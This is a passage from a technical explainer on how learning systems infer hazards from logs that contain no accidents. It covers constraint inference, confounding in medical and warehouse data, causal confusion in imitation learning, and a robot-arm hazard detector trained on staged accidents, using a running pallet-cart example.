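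A warehouse log without falls has no unsafe samples for this check. The other check, that the cost function should mark 10% to 30% of the safe data, may also mislead. If drivers spend only 1% of their time near the edge, a good cost function should mark about 1% of the log, and feedback to mark at least 10% would extend the forbidden zone far across the floor.

### What a detour reveals

A careful driver's log can contain evidence of a danger that nobody has described. Suppose a driver can take a short route along the dock, worth 10 points, or a long route round the storage racks, worth 7. A common model of a nearly rational driver makes the probability of each route proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. The driver then takes the long route with probability

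e^7 / (e^7 + e^10) = 1 / (1 + e^3) ≈ 0.05.

An occasional long trip would mean little. But under the model, the probability that the driver takes the long route on all 20 of 20 trips is about 3 in 10^27 if the short route is available, and 1 if something rules it out. The pattern therefore suggests a hidden constraint, although nobody has recorded a fall or a near miss.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a general method. Let ξ be a route, *R*(ξ) its reward and *C* a set of forbidden states and actions. If ξ avoids everything in *C*, its probability is

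*P*(ξ | *C*) = exp(β*R*(ξ)) / *Z*(*C*),

and otherwise it is 0. Here β measures how closely drivers pursue reward, and *Z*(*C*) is the sum of exp(β*R*) over all the routes that *C* allows. The rewards of the recorded routes are fixed, so the best explanation is the constraint that makes *Z*(*C*) smallest without forbidding any recorded route. In other words, it rules out as many attractive alternatives as possible. In the example, where β is 1, forbidding the short route reduces *Z* from about 23,100 to 1,100, which makes each long trip 21 times as probable.

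Taken literally, this rule would forbid everything that no driver did. Scobee and Sastry therefore consider only simple constraints, such as a single state or action. They add constraints one at a time, starting with the one that rules out the unused routes with the highest total probability, and stop when another constraint would barely improve the fit.

In a test of the method, 16 volunteers walked round an obstacle on the floor. The program had already learned from walks without the obstacle how people normally crossed the space. It correctly inferred that something blocked the middle, but also marked three clear squares as blocked. A looser stopping rule would have covered more of the obstacle at the risk of more false constraints.

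The method also requires every recorded route to satisfy the constraint. If one driver took the short route once without consequences, the program could no longer infer that the route was forbidden, no matter how many others avoided it.

### Comparing drivers with different errands

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) reduces false constraints by combining records of different tasks. Drivers who deliver to the packing area may never enter the cold store, but drivers on other errands do, so the combined records show that the cold store is allowed. If all the drivers avoid the strip beside the dock, even when crossing it would save time, a shared constraint explains this better than their individual tasks do.

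Their method repeatedly finds the most rewarding policy for each task under the current constraint, then looks for a constraint that these policies break as much as possible and the drivers do not. They proved that, for a single task, enough rounds yield a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe, if the true constraint is among the candidates.

Identifying the true constraint exactly is much harder. Kim and colleagues give a condition that requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action. A small warehouse model with 1,000 states and 5 actions would need 5,000 policies, and each would have to come from an expert who could have earned more reward by breaking the constraint.

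Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under ideal conditions, the constraint such methods find is the set of dead ends rather than the accident itself. A driver who never falls has never been in a state from which a fall was certain, so a log of safe driving looks the same whether the driver was avoiding falls or dead ends. On the platform, careful drivers are never at speed 3 with 2 free cells, and a learner could discover this boundary without seeing a fall.

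Qadri and colleagues checked the result with a simulated car that had to get past a round obstacle on about 200 different trips. They tested an agile version and a sluggish one. In both cases, the inferred region resembled the dead ends they had calculated directly, and it was larger for the sluggish car. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) builds on the multi-task method to learn control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep a machine's commands within safe limits.

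The proof assumes that the expert visits every safe state at least occasionally, but careful drivers don't. If they always start braking from speed 3 with at least 6 free cells, the states with speed 3 and 3, 4 or 5 free cells will look forbidden too. The learner then discovers the drivers' safety margin instead of the physical limit, which makes the cart slower but not less safe.

A boundary learned from a different body can be unsafe, as when the cart learns from people who can stop in less space. A boundary learned from a sluggish machine can also make an agile one needlessly cautious. Qadri and colleagues suggest inferring a constraint from each of several machines and keeping only the states that all of them avoid. Those should approximate the accident states themselves, and each machine could then use them to compute the states from which it can no longer avoid an accident.

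### Habit, preference and law

Drivers may avoid a place for reasons unrelated to danger. Scobee and Sastry's definition of a constraint covers both a legal speed limit and the limited power of a car's engine. In the warehouse, drivers might keep off the strip because of an old company rule, or because the person who trained them always went the other way.

A preference for the long route can explain the detours almost as well as a constraint. Suppose the driver likes the quiet there, so the route is worth 13 points to them instead of 7. They will then take it about 95% of the time, and the probability of 20 long trips out of 20 is 38%. Under a constraint, the probability is 100%, only about 2.6 times as high. The enormous odds in the earlier calculation depended on knowing the driver's rewards.

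*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that most methods assume the rewards are known because many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same behaviour. Learning the rewards from the same log doesn't solve the problem. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that once a constraint limits an expert's choices, the expert's behaviour no longer determines the reward, even if one ignores differences in reward that would never affect behaviour.

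Habit causes a similar error. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) predicts that its method, given records of inefficient behaviour, would infer constraints that make the behaviour look optimal. Habit also weakens the evidence, because the trips are no longer independent. If a driver chose the long route on the first day and has repeated it ever since, the 20 trips count as one choice, which an unconstrained driver would make about 5% of the time.

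Better records could rule out some of these explanations. If an urgent order raised the value of the short route from 10 points to 20, a driver who only preferred the long route would almost always switch, while one under a firm constraint would not. Comparing drivers also helps. If only trainees avoid the strip, the reason may be a rule for trainees. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method by Qiao and colleagues that sorts a mixed log by driver and infers a separate constraint for each.

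In a log, a company rule that everyone obeys would still look the same as a deadly drop. A cart that treats both as hazards loses a little time on each trip, which is usually acceptable. Missing a real hazard is worse, and that can happen wherever drivers have nothing to gain by taking the risk. In a simulated test with 100 recorded runs, Scobee and Sastry's program failed to identify a forbidden diagonal move because the move led away from the goal, so agents would hardly ever have made it even if it were allowed. Similarly, the cart can't learn from a log about an open pit in a corner of the warehouse that no driver has ever had a reason to visit.

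## How confounding makes a danger look safe

A learner can study a log of many accidents and still be wrong about what causes them. In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one program, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the care that had lowered their death rate.

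The project's most accurate programs were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They could have corrected the asthma error, for instance by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they could not see what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each factor a single weight. It had learned the same error about asthma, but they could find the weight for asthma and change it.

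Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died. It again associated asthma with a lower risk of death, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but say that someone would have to investigate before changing the model.

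### Risk with care and risk without it

Some invented numbers show the size of the error. Suppose 95% of asthmatics with pneumonia go to intensive care, where 5% of them die, and 30% of the rest die. The mortality in the records is then

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.25%.

This is well below the 11% for all patients in the dataset. But if the few who missed intensive care are typical, 30% of asthmatics would die without it. A program that predicts 6.25% is right as long as hospitals keep treating asthmatics as before, but not once a hospital uses the prediction to decide who needs treatment.

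A confounder influences both an action and its outcome, so this is not strictly confounding. Asthma leads to intensive care, which prevents death. The program's users would be mistaking the risk under existing care for the risk without it. The same mistake could occur with the pallet cart. If the owner posts a spotter at the dock whenever the floor is wet, the log may show fewer falls on wet days than on dry ones. A cart working at night without a spotter would then treat a wet floor as a sign of lower risk.

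Modern records contain the same kind of pattern. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted models that add up a separate risk curve for each measurement, so a person can inspect every curve. In pneumonia records from the late 1980s, a history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, even after the model accounted for the other recorded risk factors. The researchers then examined three collections of intensive-care records from a single hospital, together spanning three decades.

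One curve was for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In the newest collection, with 76,540 hospital stays, the risk of death was highest at moderately raised levels, between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre, and fell sharply at severe ones. Doctors' use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 and again at 6. Sodium showed a similar reversal in all three collections. Patients with sodium above 155 units were less likely to die than those at 145, the top of the healthy range, and doctors gave more water and electrolytes from about 150 upwards. Lengerich and colleagues warn that a program trained on such records could direct treatment away from the patients who benefit most, or even set a high creatinine level as a goal.

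Lengerich and colleagues also use these patterns as clues. Untreated risk should rise smoothly as a measurement gets worse, so a sudden drop suggests that somebody starts to intervene at that point. If the cart's log showed fewer falls within a metre of the edge than at two metres, the owner should ask what protects drivers there. But the owner has to know beforehand what shape the curve should have. Lengerich and colleagues add that some jumps may only reflect a shortage of data, and that confirming the cause would take prospective studies. A yes-or-no condition such as asthma has no curve to inspect, so only medical knowledge can reveal the error.

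### When a hidden cause affects the action

The heart failure drug digoxin is an example of true confounding. A large randomised trial published in 1997 found that it had no significant effect on mortality and reduced hospital admissions. Later observational studies reported that patients who took it died more often. *Digoxin–mortality: randomized vs observational comparison in the DIG trial* describes a likely reason, called prescription bias. Doctors add the drug when a patient gets worse, so the patients who take it are sicker to begin with. Even in the trial, where doctors had recorded the patients' condition in detail, statistical adjustment could not fully remove the difference between patients who had taken digoxin before it began and those who had not.

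A learner that trusted the observational studies would have avoided digoxin. Yet *Digitoxin in patients with heart failure and reduced ejection fraction* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which digitoxin, a closely related drug, lowered the combined risk of death and hospital admission for heart failure. The American College of Cardiology's *Adding Another Digit to Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy For Heart Failure?* (2025) cautions that the two drugs differ in important ways, so the benefit may not extend to digoxin.

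Doctors gave digoxin to patients already in danger, which made the drug look harmful. Conversely, a risky action looks safer than it is when people take it mainly in good conditions. Suppose the floor beside the dock is damp on half of all passes. The drivers can see this, but the log doesn't record it. The table gives invented figures for falls per 10,000 passes.

| Floor | Falls when braking late | Falls when braking early | Passes on which drivers brake late |
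|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 10 | 5 | 90% |
| Damp | 200 | 40 | 10% |

Late braking is more dangerous on both floors. But nine out of ten late-braking passes take place on a dry floor, so the log records 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29 falls per 10,000 of them. Nine out of ten early-braking passes take place on a damp floor, so the log records 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 40 = 36.5 falls per 10,000. A learner without data on the floor will rate late braking as safer. If the cart then brakes late on every pass, it will fall 105 times per 10,000 passes, compared with 22.5 if it always brakes early.

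Researchers write do(*a*) for an intervention, which means setting the action to *a* from outside, regardless of the circumstances. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, set the two quantities side by side. Let *u* be the condition of the floor. The log gives

*P*(fall | *s*, *a*) = Σ_*u* *P*(fall | *s*, *a*, *u*) *P*(*u* | *s*, *a*),

while the cart needs

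*P*(fall | *s*, do(*a*)) = Σ_*u* *P*(fall | *s*, *a*, *u*) *P*(*u* | *s*).

The two sums differ only in the last factor. The first weights each floor by how often drivers chose the action on it, and the second by how common the floor is. The second line is called the adjustment formula. Anyone can calculate its result from the log if the log records the floor, no other hidden factor influences both braking and falls, and drivers sometimes took each action on each floor. The adjustment should not include anything the action causes. Late braking causes falls by making the cart skid, so a learner that compared only passes with equal skidding would miss the harm.

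If nobody recorded the floor, the true effect may be impossible to recover. *Causal Inference by Surrogate Experiments* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) explains that one can prove this by describing two worlds that have the same causal diagram and produce identical data, but in which the intervention has different results. Suppose drivers brake late on half of all passes and never fall. In the first world, late braking is harmless on any floor. In the second, late braking on a damp floor always causes a fall, but the drivers brake late only when the floor is dry. The logs from the two worlds are identical, however long they are. A cart that always brakes late will never fall in the first world, but in the second it will fall whenever the floor is damp, which is on half its passes.

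Good coverage doesn't prevent this, because both logs contain thousands of examples of late braking. Pessimism doesn't help either, since it penalises actions that are rare in the log. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, found that values learned with CQL, the pessimistic method described earlier, did not solve the problem for a simulated hopping robot that could not sense the angle of its thigh, although the agent that produced the data could. The sepsis study of dead ends may have the same problem.

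### Copying the brake light

An imitator doesn't need to estimate what an action causes, but it can still mistake an effect of the demonstrator's action for the reason behind it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained to drive from images that include the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and it drives well.

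Training favours the light because it predicts the driver's braking at almost every step. Suppose a log of 1,000 steps contains ten stops, each with ten steps of braking, and the light in each picture shows whether the driver was braking one step earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only at the first step of each stop and the first step after it ends, so it makes 20 errors and is right 98% of the time. But half of those errors are at the moments when the driver first saw a reason to brake. When the network drives by this rule, the light is off at first, so the network doesn't brake and the light stays off.

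Extra information can thus make a copier worse. De Haan and colleagues showed this in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to what the copier could see. Copiers with this information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the copier with the extra information predicted the expert's moves better on recordings it hadn't been trained on, but scored lower when it played.

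They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. A copier given the car's past path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it, but it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other, and needed 2.9 human interventions, compared with 1.3. The collision figures varied widely between runs. Testing on more of the expert's recordings would not have revealed the fault, because the light and the braking occur together in all of them.

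De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that can imitate the expert using any subset of its inputs, and then find out which subset works. To find it, they either ask the expert what to do in selected situations or let the candidate policies act and compare their rewards. Both methods go beyond passive observation, and with the second, a cart near the dock would drive over the edge if it tried out the policy that relies on the brake light.

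Seven years later, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call this family of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They note that some researchers deny that causation is the issue and instead blame the way the copier's own actions change the situations it faces. The cart fails to brake under either explanation. Guo and colleagues also observe that each known case has needed its own fix, apart from the demanding general remedy of asking an expert during practice.

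Guo and colleagues trained a small network to correct a large robot model, using the moments when a person took over. If the small network receives the large model's intended action, it can fit its training target by cancelling that action and trying to generate the person's action from scratch, which is too hard for it. More data can't remove this shortcut, because the shortcut solves the training problem exactly. They therefore withheld the intended action from the small network. With two hours of human data, their full system raised a robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10% to 53%.

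Withholding an input doesn't always work. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone controller copied its own last velocity command, and when the designers hid the command, the controller relied on the measured velocity instead. Withholding an input can also remove useful information. According to *BPP* (2026), robot designers often leave out past observations because including them makes imitation worse, but a cart's speed can't be determined from the current image alone. *BPP* keeps part of the history by having a vision-language model pick out a few meaningful moments.

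Larger datasets don't always help. *Workspace Models* (2026) found that a robot's success fell as its designers gave it a longer history, and that adding demonstrations seemed to stop helping. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) explains that more data reduces shortcuts only if it adds the relevant variation. An hour of driving with a broken brake light would teach the network more about the light than a thousand hours with a working one. Similarly, distracting movement in video misleads a learner as long as it keeps accompanying the action.

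Knowing how the sensors work can replace some of this variation. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), wind disturbed the compass of a simulated four-legged robot crossing a maze. Ordinary copiers relied on the compass and steered into walls when the wind changed. Copiers that left out the compass learned to navigate by position, joint angles and speed. But the researchers knew which instrument the wind affected because they had built the maze.

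### Three ways to use a confounded log

Sometimes the log contains a proxy, a recorded sign of the hidden factor. Suppose the warehouse has a humidity sensor that identifies the floor's condition correctly 80% of the time. Using its readings in the adjustment formula as if they were always right gives 42 falls per 10,000 for late braking and 34 for early braking. These estimates correctly rank late braking as more dangerous, but the estimate for late braking is still less than half its true risk of 105 per 10,000.

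More elaborate methods use several proxies, or an instrument, which is something that affects the outcome only by changing the action. If a dispatcher marked orders as urgent at random, the floor would be damp equally often for urgent and ordinary orders. If drivers braked later on urgent orders, any difference in falls would then come from the braking, unless urgency also made them corner faster. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines such methods with pessimism, which accounts for the uncertainty due to limited data. The guarantees depend on assumptions about how the proxies and instruments relate to the hidden factor, and a log alone is generally not enough to confirm these assumptions.

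A learner without proxies can assume a limit on how strong the confounding is, then calculate the range of effects compatible with that limit. A common measure, Γ, limits how far the hidden factor can change the odds that someone takes an action. A Γ of 1 means the factor has no influence on those odds, and a Γ of 2 means it can at most double them. Steier explains that a narrow range makes the estimate trustworthy, while a wide one means the hidden factor might account for the whole apparent effect.

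*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) compared treatment with and without antibiotics in a sepsis simulator. Its method could still identify the better policy with Γ as high as 5.6, while a naive method failed beyond 1.75. However, this result assumes that the hidden factor influenced only one decision. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that when it can influence every decision, the ranges stop being informative at a Γ of about 1.5. This happens because the distortions can multiply, so a factor of 1.5 at each of ten decisions could become a factor of about 58.

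A damp floor affects a driver's decisions all the way along the dock, and it can affect each one strongly. In the example, the odds of late braking are 9 to 1 on a dry floor and 1 to 9 on a damp one, so Γ is 81. An analyst who assumed that Γ was at most 5 would get a range that looked reassuring but might not contain the true value, and could not detect the mistake from the log.

A more cautious approach is to plan for the worst environment that could have produced the log. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a lower limit on the value of each action:

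*Q*(*s*, *a*) = π_β(*a* | *s*) × [usual estimate from the log] + (1 − π_β(*a* | *s*)) × [*r*_min + γ min over *s*′ of max over *a*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

The log records what followed *a* only when the demonstrator chose it. The demonstrator may have had a hidden reason to avoid *a* on the other occasions, so for those the formula uses the lowest possible reward, *r*_min, followed by the worst next state.

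Li and colleagues tested this on twelve Atari games, hiding part of the screen from the learner but not from the demonstrator. In Pong, the hidden part included the opponent's paddle. The demonstrator tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so a learner that couldn't see the opponent would overrate shots to the centre. A standard learner trained on this data lost almost every point, while the worst-case learner won nearly every one. Averaged over the twelve games, the worst-case learner scored 1.04 and the standard learner 0.10, on a scale where random play gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 1.

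These games were favourable to caution. Li and colleagues hid features that a good player could do without, such as the score and the opponent's position, so a strong policy existed that didn't need them. At the dock, the hidden floor decides whether the cart falls. The worst outcome is also far worse than losing a point. Drivers brake late on half of all passes, so the formula assumes that late braking would have caused a fall on every one of the others. The worst-case risk is

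0.5 × 0.29% + 0.5 × 100% ≈ 50.15%

for late braking and about 50.18% for early braking. Both are valid upper limits, since the true risks are 1.05% and 0.225%, but they are useless as estimates. A cart that picked the lower one would choose late braking, the more dangerous action.

Juliani and colleagues use the opposite limit, the best result compatible with a confounded log, to guide an agent that then learns by acting. This speeds up learning in simulation, but near a drop, an agent that assumes the best about untried actions would soon try a fatal one.

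### Learning to experiment by watching

A log of experiments might separate the effect of an action from the reasons for it, even if a log of ordinary driving can't. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a program could learn how to experiment just by imitating recorded experimenters.

The simplest environment has five variables, A to E, whose causal links change in every episode. An expert program first sets each variable in turn and observes the effect on the others. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and uses what it found to choose the best intervention. The learner trained only on recordings of this expert, and D never influenced E, directly or indirectly, in any of them.

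Lampinen and colleagues then let the learner act in new episodes where D was the strongest influence on E. It ran its own experiments, discovered the link and achieved close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy much better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever intervention had produced the highest value, or following correlations. The learner doesn't need to know the links in advance because it copies a fixed routine for finding them, which produces new evidence each time. In a follow-up test, learners that could only observe the new system failed.

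The learner could also adapt its experiments. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the learner tested only those, even in combinations missing from the recordings. Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental data remain experimental when someone else reads them. This also applies to data from the staged crashes mentioned earlier.

They acknowledge that their causal systems were small and had no feedback loops, and that active learning can still be much more effective. The recorded expert also experimented thoroughly, whereas warehouse drivers rarely try something just to see what happens. The most important difference for the cart is that no experiment in these environments could hurt anyone.

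### When the experiment is the dangerous act

A cart that copied the expert's routine literally would try every action beside the dock and learn the effect of braking too late by falling. So it needs a safe experiment that is still informative about the dangerous action.

Bareinboim and Pearl studied whether an experiment on one variable can replace an experiment on another. For example, researchers can't set people's cholesterol directly, but they can assign diets at random. In the simplest case, this reveals the effect of cholesterol on heart disease if diet affects the disease only through cholesterol and no hidden factor directly influences both cholesterol and the disease. If such a factor exists, assigning diets isn't enough to reveal that effect.

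This kind of substitution makes an experiment possible but doesn't make it harmless. The researchers still have to observe how often people with high cholesterol become ill. Similarly, the owner could assign speed limits at random to learn how speed affects falls, but would still have to count the falls of the faster carts.

A safer option is to divide the accident into steps and test only the harmless ones. If cleaners have waxed the whole floor, a trial stop from speed 3 in the middle of an aisle will take 4 cells instead of 3, and the cart can then leave more room beside the edge. The trial also avoids the confounding, because the cart brakes to test the floor and not because the floor looks dry. The cart could learn to do this from recordings of drivers who try their brakes at the start of a shift.

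The cart can apply the trial's result to the dock only if the floor there is equally slippery. If only the strip beside the edge is damp, the cart would have to test that strip, perhaps at speed 1 and well back from the drop, and then estimate how the result changes with speed. Some hazards can't be detected at low intensity. For example, a metal plate bridging the gap between the dock and a lorry might carry a half-loaded cart without bending but collapse under a full load, so no number of successful trials with light loads would reveal its limit.

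Written explanations can supply information that a safe experiment leaves out. Lampinen and colleagues trained learners on scenes in which the object that earned a reward always differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture, so the reward alone could not show which feature mattered. Some learners also had to predict written explanations that mentioned shape, while others had to predict explanations that mentioned texture. When the researchers later separated the features, these learners chose objects by the feature their explanations had mentioned. The researchers also gave four worked examples to Chinchilla, an early language model trained only on text. Chinchilla could apply the method of experimenting to a feature that had never been the correct one in the examples, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

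In the test with the three features, every learner saw the same scenes and rewards, so what each one learned depended only on the explanations it was given. A false explanation would have affected the learning just as much. In the cart example, a log note giving the driver's true reason, such as "braked late because the floor was dry", would remove the confusion, while a note saying "late braking is fine here" would strengthen it.

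Researchers disagree about how far to trust causal knowledge that comes from text. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that language models pick up real causal structure because the people who wrote scientific texts understood it, and cites tests in which GPT-4 identified the direction of cause and effect far more often than chance. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) replies that such answers may rest on word associations or invented mechanisms. It recommends that language models help with the analysis but never supply the causal conclusions. Because mistakes about hazards can do harm, one reasonable compromise is to let a cart slow down, but not speed up, on the basis of text alone.

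Anyone who had read that hospitals send asthmatics straight to intensive care would have known not to trust the asthma rule. They still would not have known the death rate without that care, and no hospital could ethically withhold treatment to measure it. The cart, by contrast, can learn from a manual that damp floors lengthen braking and then make a trial stop to measure by how much. For the metal plate, it would need a written load limit.

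## What staged practice adds to observation

Staged practice means causing a hazard on purpose, under conditions where it can't hurt anyone, and recording what led to it. For example, the maker of a metal dock plate can find its load limit by loading one until it bends, with nobody on it. Staged practice can provide accident records that careful drivers' logs lack, and it avoids confounding because the tester chooses the action.

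### Turning expert motions into accidents

In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) staged hazards for robot arms, mostly in simulation. They began with expert demonstrations, which rarely include a collision or a dropped object. A program returned the simulator to a moment in a demonstration and altered roughly the next second of motion. It might lower the gripper's target into the table, push further into an object than the expert did, loosen the grip on a carried object, or release the object before anything supported it. Cruder changes shifted the whole motion, sped it up or delayed one of the two arms. In a few scenes, the program moved a knife towards a simulated person's hand.

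The simulator then runs the altered motion. The motion is labelled risky if it does harm, for example if the robot knocks into something it should not touch, or an object drops more than 3 centimetres within half a second of leaving the gripper. Otherwise it is labelled safe. The team had to run every motion because the same commands can be harmless in one arrangement of objects and cause a collision in another. When they ran two fixed sequences of commands in 80 arrangements each, 79 of the 160 runs ended in contact.

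This produced 25,434 labelled windows of motion, 7,392 of them risky. All but 258 came from simulators, and generating most of the simulated data took about 62 hours on eight graphics processors. Two people who checked a random sample of 300 windows agreed with 95.7% of the labels.

As with the staged car crashes described earlier, a detector that only receives these results is still a passive observer.

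### Scoring a motion before the robot makes it

The robot's policy in WAtcher proposes 16 commands at a time, and part of the same model can predict video. Before the robot moves, this part predicts what the cameras would show at the end of the proposed motion. A small separate network called Safe-Guard then receives the current camera views, the state of the robot, the 16 commands and the predicted pictures. It estimates a risk between 0 and 1 for each command and for the motion as a whole, and takes the highest:

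ρ = max(*r*_1, …, *r*_16, *r*_whole).

If ρ reaches a set threshold, the robot backs away and the policy proposes a new motion. In simulation, the robot stops after three rejections in a row. The check adds 32 milliseconds to each decision.

Shan and colleagues measured the detector by its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hazards it catches and the share of safe motions it lets through. Guessing scores 50%. On one set of test windows, Safe-Guard scored 84.9% without predicted pictures and 89.7% with them. The gain was only 1.1 points, instead of 4.8, when the pictures were predicted for the policy's intended motion rather than the altered motion being tested. The pictures helped most with dropped objects, because the commands show where the gripper will go but not whether its grip will hold.

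In 400 simulated trials, Safe-Guard reduced the share with a hazard from 27.0% to 10.8%, and the robot completed slightly more tasks. About four in five rejections were false alarms. These matter little for the arm, which can usually back away safely, but a cart that stopped this readily might be useless in a busy aisle.

### A fairer comparison with general models

Shan and colleagues also compiled 300 questions, 100 about hazardous motions and 200 about safe ones. Half of the safe motions start from the same situation as a hazardous one, so a model can't do well just by recognising dangerous-looking scenes. Safe-Guard scored 94.2%, compared with 72.5% for GPT-6-Astra and 63.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, two general models that take both text and images.

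Safe-Guard had advantages besides staged practice, so these gaps do not measure the value of that practice. The general models received the camera views, the robot's state and the commands, with an explanation of each number, but not the predicted pictures, the exact rules for what counted as a hazard or any examples. Their scores also depended on the form of the commands. Seven of the ten general models tested scored above 88% on collisions when the commands described the gripper's movement directly, but seven of the ten caught at most 5 of the 17 collisions when the commands gave the joint angles of two arms.

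GPT-6-Astra's score rose to 81.0% when it received the predicted pictures, a drawing of the gripper's path, the rules and an example of each category. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller general model, on the same staged hazards as Safe-Guard. It also received the predicted pictures and the drawn path, and scored 91.1%.

| Model | Trained on staged hazards | Predicted pictures | 300 questions | Unfamiliar tasks |
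|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | No | 63.3% | not tested |
| Detector trained on safe motions only | No | No | 65.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-6-Astra | No | No | 72.5% | 68.0% |
| GPT-6-Astra with extra information | A few examples | Yes | 81.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training | Yes | Yes | 91.1% | 73.7% |
| Safe-Guard | Yes | Yes | 94.2% | 75.9% |

Safe-Guard's specialised design therefore accounts for only about 3 points of its lead. The 10-point gap between the trained Qwen model and the well-informed GPT-6-Astra is a better estimate of what thousands of staged examples add. The estimate is still rough, because these are different models and the comparison did not include Qwen3-VL-8B before its training.

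The results for staged practice are less favourable in the last column, which covers four tasks that were missing from the detectors' training data. On a sample of 200 questions from these tasks, an earlier version of Safe-Guard scored 77.0%, and the lead over GPT-6-Astra, the well-informed general model, shrank to 2.6 points. GPT-6-Astra caught 43 of the 57 hazards in the sample, compared with Safe-Guard's 36, but it also flagged 27% of the safe motions, compared with Safe-Guard's 9%.

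Shan and colleagues found a similar limit when they left one kind of staged hazard at a time out of Safe-Guard's training data. Safe-Guard caught 61.3% of the missing kind on average, and only 44% when it was an object slowly slipping from the grip, so staged practice mainly teaches the hazards that people thought to stage.

The detector trained only on safe motions is the closest equivalent to a learner with careful drivers' records. It flags any motion that looks unlike the safe ones, and on a larger test it caught 39% of hazards. But it uses a different method from Safe-Guard, so we can't attribute its low score entirely to the lack of accidents in its training data.

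### Ten staged runs on a real arm

For the test on a real robot arm, the researchers altered demonstrations with a mug and a box. Ten runs gave 258 windows, and a person checked every label. The researchers used 196 windows to adapt the simulator-trained detector to the arm and the other 62 to validate it.

The researchers then set up three dangerous situations with 20 layouts each. In the first, the policy did its task with a bottle in its path, and in the second, with a cup near the edge of the table. In the third, the researchers lowered the gripper's target by 3 centimetres so it would press into the table. Hazards occurred in 43 of the 60 runs without Safe-Guard and in 6 with it, and completed tasks rose from 18 to 44. Safe-Guard raised false alarms in 3 of 60 matching layouts without the danger.

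The lowered gripper closely resembled the staged training data, so success there is the least surprising. Excluding that situation, hazards still fell from 29 to 5 in 40 runs. These results show that a detector can generalize from a mug and a box to a bottle and a cup, at least on the same arm.

The arm needed both sources of data. A detector trained only on the 196 real windows left 23 hazards, and one trained only in simulation left 25. The real-only detector fitted its training windows almost perfectly but did much worse on the 62 others, which suggests that it had too few examples. The simulation-only detector had many more examples, but they came from a different robot. These results suggest staging most of the pallet cart's accidents in a simulator and a few harmless ones on the warehouse floor.

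### What models know from text and images

Some of the 300 questions are about a robot cutting vegetables beside a person. The hazardous and safe versions differ only in the position of the person's hand. Eight of the ten general models recognised every hazard, but seven of those eight also flagged at least 86% of the safe versions as hazardous. They had learned to associate a knife near a person with danger, but not to predict whether a particular cut would reach the person's hand.

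The ASIMOV benchmarks, which draw on the hospital injury reports described earlier, test this kind of general knowledge. The first version, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, made some questions harder by adding a detail that reverses the right answer. Jindal and colleagues built the second version, which tested the September 2025 models described earlier. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate at recognising risks on video than in text, and GPT-5 was 40% less accurate.

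Another part of that benchmark described the limits of a robot's body, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm. The models then had to point to objects in a picture that the robot could handle safely. Their choices broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, and the best of them erred most often on the shape and type of the gripper. Injury reports describe human bodies, so it is unsurprising that models are less accurate about what a particular gripper can hold.

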